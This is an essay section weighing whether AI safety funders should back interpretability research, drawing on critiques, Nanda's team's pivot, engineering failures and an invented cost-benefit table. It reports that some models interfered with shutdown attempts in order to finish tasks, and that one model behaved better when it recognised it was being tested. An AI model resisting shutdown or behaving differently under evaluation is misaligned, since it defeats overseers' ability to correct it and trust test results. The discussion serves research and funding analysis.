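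One of Segerie's examples is prediction. Defenders had said that the discovery of induction heads showed how models can gain abilities suddenly. Segerie replies that researchers found the sudden gain by measuring performance during training, and that interpretability only showed which parts of the model appeared at the same time. He thinks the field mostly explains phenomena that others have already found. Much of engineering history followed the same order, and the explanations were still useful. For example, investigators explained the Comet crashes only after they happened, but their findings helped prevent others.

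Segerie's doubts about searching a model for dangerous features are better founded. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising danger. The abilities that worry people, such as hacking, come from many features working together. A deceptive model also need not be planning any deception when researchers look inside it, just as a robot that cleans factories has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Segerie took that comparison from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had listed eight levels of interpretability. Only the two highest levels would help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two.

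Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, commented on the post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that breakthroughs open up possibilities that people find hard to imagine beforehand. The history of radio supports him, since Maxwell had no wireless telegraph in mind. But the objection applies to every field of basic research, so it doesn't give funders a reason to choose interpretability over the others.

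*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that Segerie raised three valid general doubts, but argues that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. That is a reasonable standard for saying that nobody should do the research. A funder needs to expect more than a noticeable difference, because most work that makes one will still be less worth funding than something else.

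Segerie has since softened his position. He says sparse autoencoders worked better than he expected and that using interpretability to audit a model for deception is no longer completely out of reach, though he still thinks such audits are much simpler without it. The tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the best counterexample to his main complaint. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team, reports that suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its measured rate of misbehaviour from zero to about 8 per cent.

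### Whether a large model has a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone can explain a large model part by part. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. He and Hiscott compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules.

Their central argument is that an explanation of an advanced model has to leave things out if a person is to hold it in mind. The numbers that make up the model fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short a description captured everything the model did, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect the explanation to leave out unusual cases, where risks often arise.

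This is a good argument against a complete explanation but a weaker one against a partial explanation, because an engineer rarely needs to explain everything about a machine. The Comet investigators could not have described every grain of metal in the cabin, and they didn't need to once they knew where the stress was highest. For AI, the difficulty is knowing in advance which details can be ignored.

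The pair also point to interpretability's poor record. Researchers have announced one promising method after another since 2015, including maps of the parts of an image that supposedly decided a model's answer. In a 2020 test, such maps hardly changed when researchers replaced parts of the model with random numbers. A 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, took months to find some of the parts involved in a single task, and those parts explained less when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions.

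Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into explaining models part by part, but they would still study models' internals. They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many units and use those patterns to control behaviour, without first explaining how the units produce them. The steering methods and probes that have worked best in practice take this approach. By the definitions used for older technologies, it puts measured regularities before theories of the mechanism, as bridge engineers did when they made progress on flutter.

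By the end of 2025 Nanda's team had moved some way towards this view. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now ties each project to a task that gives clear feedback and bears on safety, and it tries simple methods before complicated ones. The team regretted spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity, because nobody knew what level of accuracy would make them useful. Hendrycks thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly and added that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

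Others thought the team had gone too far. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had worked them out. A more recent critique, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that once researchers have to beat behavioural methods on some metric, work survives if it scores well, whether or not it explains anything.

The historical evidence is mixed, since Project Hindsight mostly credited research with a practical aim and TRACES mostly credited research without one. But the research in TRACES often came decades before the innovation. Research on software may lead to innovations sooner, but a funder who expects dangerous systems within a few years still has good reason to prefer projects with a definite purpose.

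### Side effects on capability

A separate objection is that interpretability may do harm by helping developers build more powerful models before they know how to control them. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* predicts that most interpretability research will advance capabilities rather than oversight. Segerie argues that developers will find it easier to use a discovery to make a model faster than to make it safer, because they have clear measures of performance but not of safety. His example is a technique for reading a model's provisional answer before it has finished computing. Researchers could have used it to look for deception, but the concrete application he found was a very similar method for making models run faster.

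A stricter version of the worry applies even to knowledge that looks harmless. If researchers understand a model better but still have no reliable way to change it, nobody can control it any better, but developers may still learn how to improve the next one. On this view, research on steering models is safer to publish than research that only describes them.

Some interpretability researchers accept that their work could speed up AI progress but think the tradeoff is worthwhile. If understanding a model became the best way to improve it, developers would have a commercial reason to build models they understood. The history of bridges offers mixed support for this argument, since the designers of the first Tacoma bridge used deflection theory to save money but did not understand the rest of the problem.

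So far the side effect on capability looks small, with H3 as the clearest case. Segerie now thinks he was probably wrong about the danger. But this shouldn't reassure a funder much, because the ratio of the safety effect to the capability effect is what matters, and the effect on safety has also been small.

### Studying a failure before it happens

If explanations usually follow failures, someone could argue that safety funders should pay for explanations before the failures happen. No single manufacturer has much reason to investigate a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, especially when its competitors would benefit from the results. A government or a charity could fund that work instead. But the same history suggests that it might fund the wrong research. If a foundation had asked bridge designers in the 1930s what to study, they would probably not have chosen wind.

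Cheap failures that people survive can show what to study before a disaster does. Suppose that minor failures happen *r* times as often as disasters with the same cause, and that both occur at random. The chance that a minor failure comes first is

*r* / (*r* + 1)

With 20 minor failures for every disaster, people have about a 95 per cent chance of getting a warning. If only half of possible disasters have a minor form, the chance drops to about 48 per cent. The warning helps only if somebody works out what caused the minor failure.

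A minor failure can also mislead people about a more serious one. At Tacoma, engineers studied the bridge's galloping for months, but this helped them little in predicting the twisting. A developer who studies a model's small lies may likewise learn little about how a more capable model would behave if it had a chance to take control of something important.

AI produces many survivable failures, because millions of people use the models, and researchers can rerun a failure as often as they like. Nanda described one to Wiblin. Researchers elsewhere had reported that models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, and Nanda worried that this was an early sign of self-preservation. A colleague read the reasoning one model wrote while working on ten maths problems, and it included the point that a shutdown would prevent the model from finishing them. When the team changed the instructions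 to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped entirely.

The investigation cost little and didn't require looking inside the model. It also changed how worried people should be, which is useful even if it doesn't lead to a fix. But the investigation doesn't show that a more capable model would give in as readily, or that its written reasoning would be as honest.

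Because nobody knows which failure will matter, it may be wiser to fund the ability to investigate than to fund one particular theory. The British government could hand the Comet wreckage to Farnborough in 1954 because it already had a laboratory there with people who understood structures. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had only six days. A standing team would be better prepared for the next incident if it had access to the models, copies saved at different stages of training, and tools it had tested on smaller incidents.

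### What a grant has to achieve

A small model makes the funder's choice clearer. Suppose that a grant lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *s*. It also brings dangerous capability forward by a time *c*, and each day of lost preparation adds *h* to the risk. The grant reduces risk on balance if

*s* > *hc*, or equivalently *s*/*c* > *h*

Funding interpretability is the best use of the money only if *s* − *hc* is larger than for anything else the same sum could buy. The figures in this table are all invented and are in percentage points of risk, with *h* set at 0.001 points a day.

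| Use of $10 million (invented figures) | *s* | *c* | *hc* | *s* − *hc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing failures of current models | 0.020 | 2 days | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| Open-ended study of how models work | 0.010 | 12 days | 0.012 | −0.002 |
| More behavioural tests | 0.015 | 1 day | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Better protection against theft of models | 0.025 | 0 days | 0 | 0.025 |

In this example the diagnosis grant is worthwhile, but protecting models from theft would do more good. The open-ended study slightly increases risk. If *h* were half as large, the study's *hc* would drop to 0.006 and it would reduce risk by 0.004 points. So two funders who agree about the research can disagree about the grant if they value a day of preparation differently.

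The history of engineering bears mainly on the ratio of *s* to *c*. It shows that the same knowledge can both prevent failures and improve performance, and that research prompted by a failure tends to be used first to prevent a repeat. That is a reason to give diagnosis a higher ratio than open-ended study, but it doesn't support ratios as precise as those in the table. The history provides much less evidence about *h*, which depends on what governments and companies would do with extra time. It provides almost none about the alternatives, since evidence about boilers can't show whether $10 million would prevent more harm if it were spent on computer security.

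How people use the results also affects *s*. Amodei writes that companies keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its mistakes, and he expects interpretability to make those uses possible. Each use might then be safer while models took on more dangerous jobs. Builders face the same choice when better knowledge of a material lets them reduce a safety margin.

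Some alternatives reduce risk by allowing more time to prepare. Amodei wants the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, partly because democracies could use some of a one- or two-year lead to make interpretability work. With the invented *h* above, an extra half year of preparation would lower risk by about 0.18 points, ten times as much as the diagnosis grant. The real figure could be far smaller, and export controls have drawbacks. But a funder who looks only at research projects won't compare them with policies like this.

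### Who pays now

AI companies do most of the prominent interpretability work. Anthropic has made it central to its research since the company was founded, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have teams. Start-ups such as Goodfire sell interpretability tools, and Amodei says that Anthropic invests in such companies. Universities, non-profit groups and independent researchers do the rest, with support from grants. Amodei proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He thinks it is too early to require particular tests, because nobody yet knows what such a law should include.

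Spending on interpretability is hard to establish because companies rarely report it separately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions in passing that tens of millions of dollars went into the field before enthusiasm faded in 2024 and 2025. The number of researchers gives a rough check. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that the field had grown to a couple of hundred people. If each costs, at a guess, $250,000 to $500,000 a year in pay and computing, 200 people cost $50 million to $100 million a year. Planning a large grant would require better figures.

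Companies also have commercial reasons to fund interpretability. Amodei says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries where customers want explanations. For example, American law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so a model that nobody can explain is hard to sell to them. Amodei invites competitors who don't want Anthropic to have that advantage to invest in interpretability too.

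The case for a grant is weaker if companies would have funded the same work anyway. Suppose they would have done 80 per cent of the diagnosis project. The grant then adds only the remaining fifth, so *s* and *c* both shrink to a fifth, and the net benefit falls from 0.018 to 0.0036 points. The ratio of *s* to *c* stays the same, so the project is still worth doing, but more behavioural tests would now be a much better use of the money if nobody else was going to fund them.

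It weakens the case much less for work that companies have little reason to do. A company can charge a bank for explaining why a model refused a loan, but it can't charge anyone for reducing a small risk to the whole world, most of which would fall on people who aren't its customers. It may also hesitate to publish evidence that its safety tests are misleading. Segerie suspects that some safety research mainly serves to make the rest of a laboratory's work look respectable. Outside investigators are valuable even if that suspicion is wrong.

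### Projects that the history favours

The older cases most strongly support diagnosing failures that have already happened, because repairs made without knowing the cause can miss it, as they did after the first Comet crash of 1954. A good diagnosis project in AI would start from a real incident and try to predict in which new situations the behaviour will return, so that researchers could test the prediction. The grant should pay for an answer and let the team choose its methods, since reading what the model wrote was enough in the shutdown case.

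Checking whether a test represents real use has a similarly good record. An AI model that recognises a test creates the same problem as de Havilland's unrepresentative test cabin, and evidence from inside models has already helped to expose this problem. Such work is easier to judge than most interpretability research because people can see whether it changes the result of a test they rely on. Funders could pay for it whenever a developer's case for releasing a model depends on good behaviour in tests.

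A third kind of project would measure how often internal and behavioural methods miss the same fault. Companies that sell interpretability tools have no strong reason to measure this, because they could find that their product duplicates a cheaper one.

Safety funders have less reason to pay for research driven by general curiosity about models. It may eventually produce the deepest results, as research on electrons in crystals did for the transistor, but the history gives no reason to expect those results to favour safety. Other funders have reasons to support it. Potts thinks that interpretability is opening up research in linguistics and cognitive science, and he advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". If it follows his advice, science agencies could fund the open-ended work, and safety funders could keep their money for questions that someone needs answered before a model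 is released.
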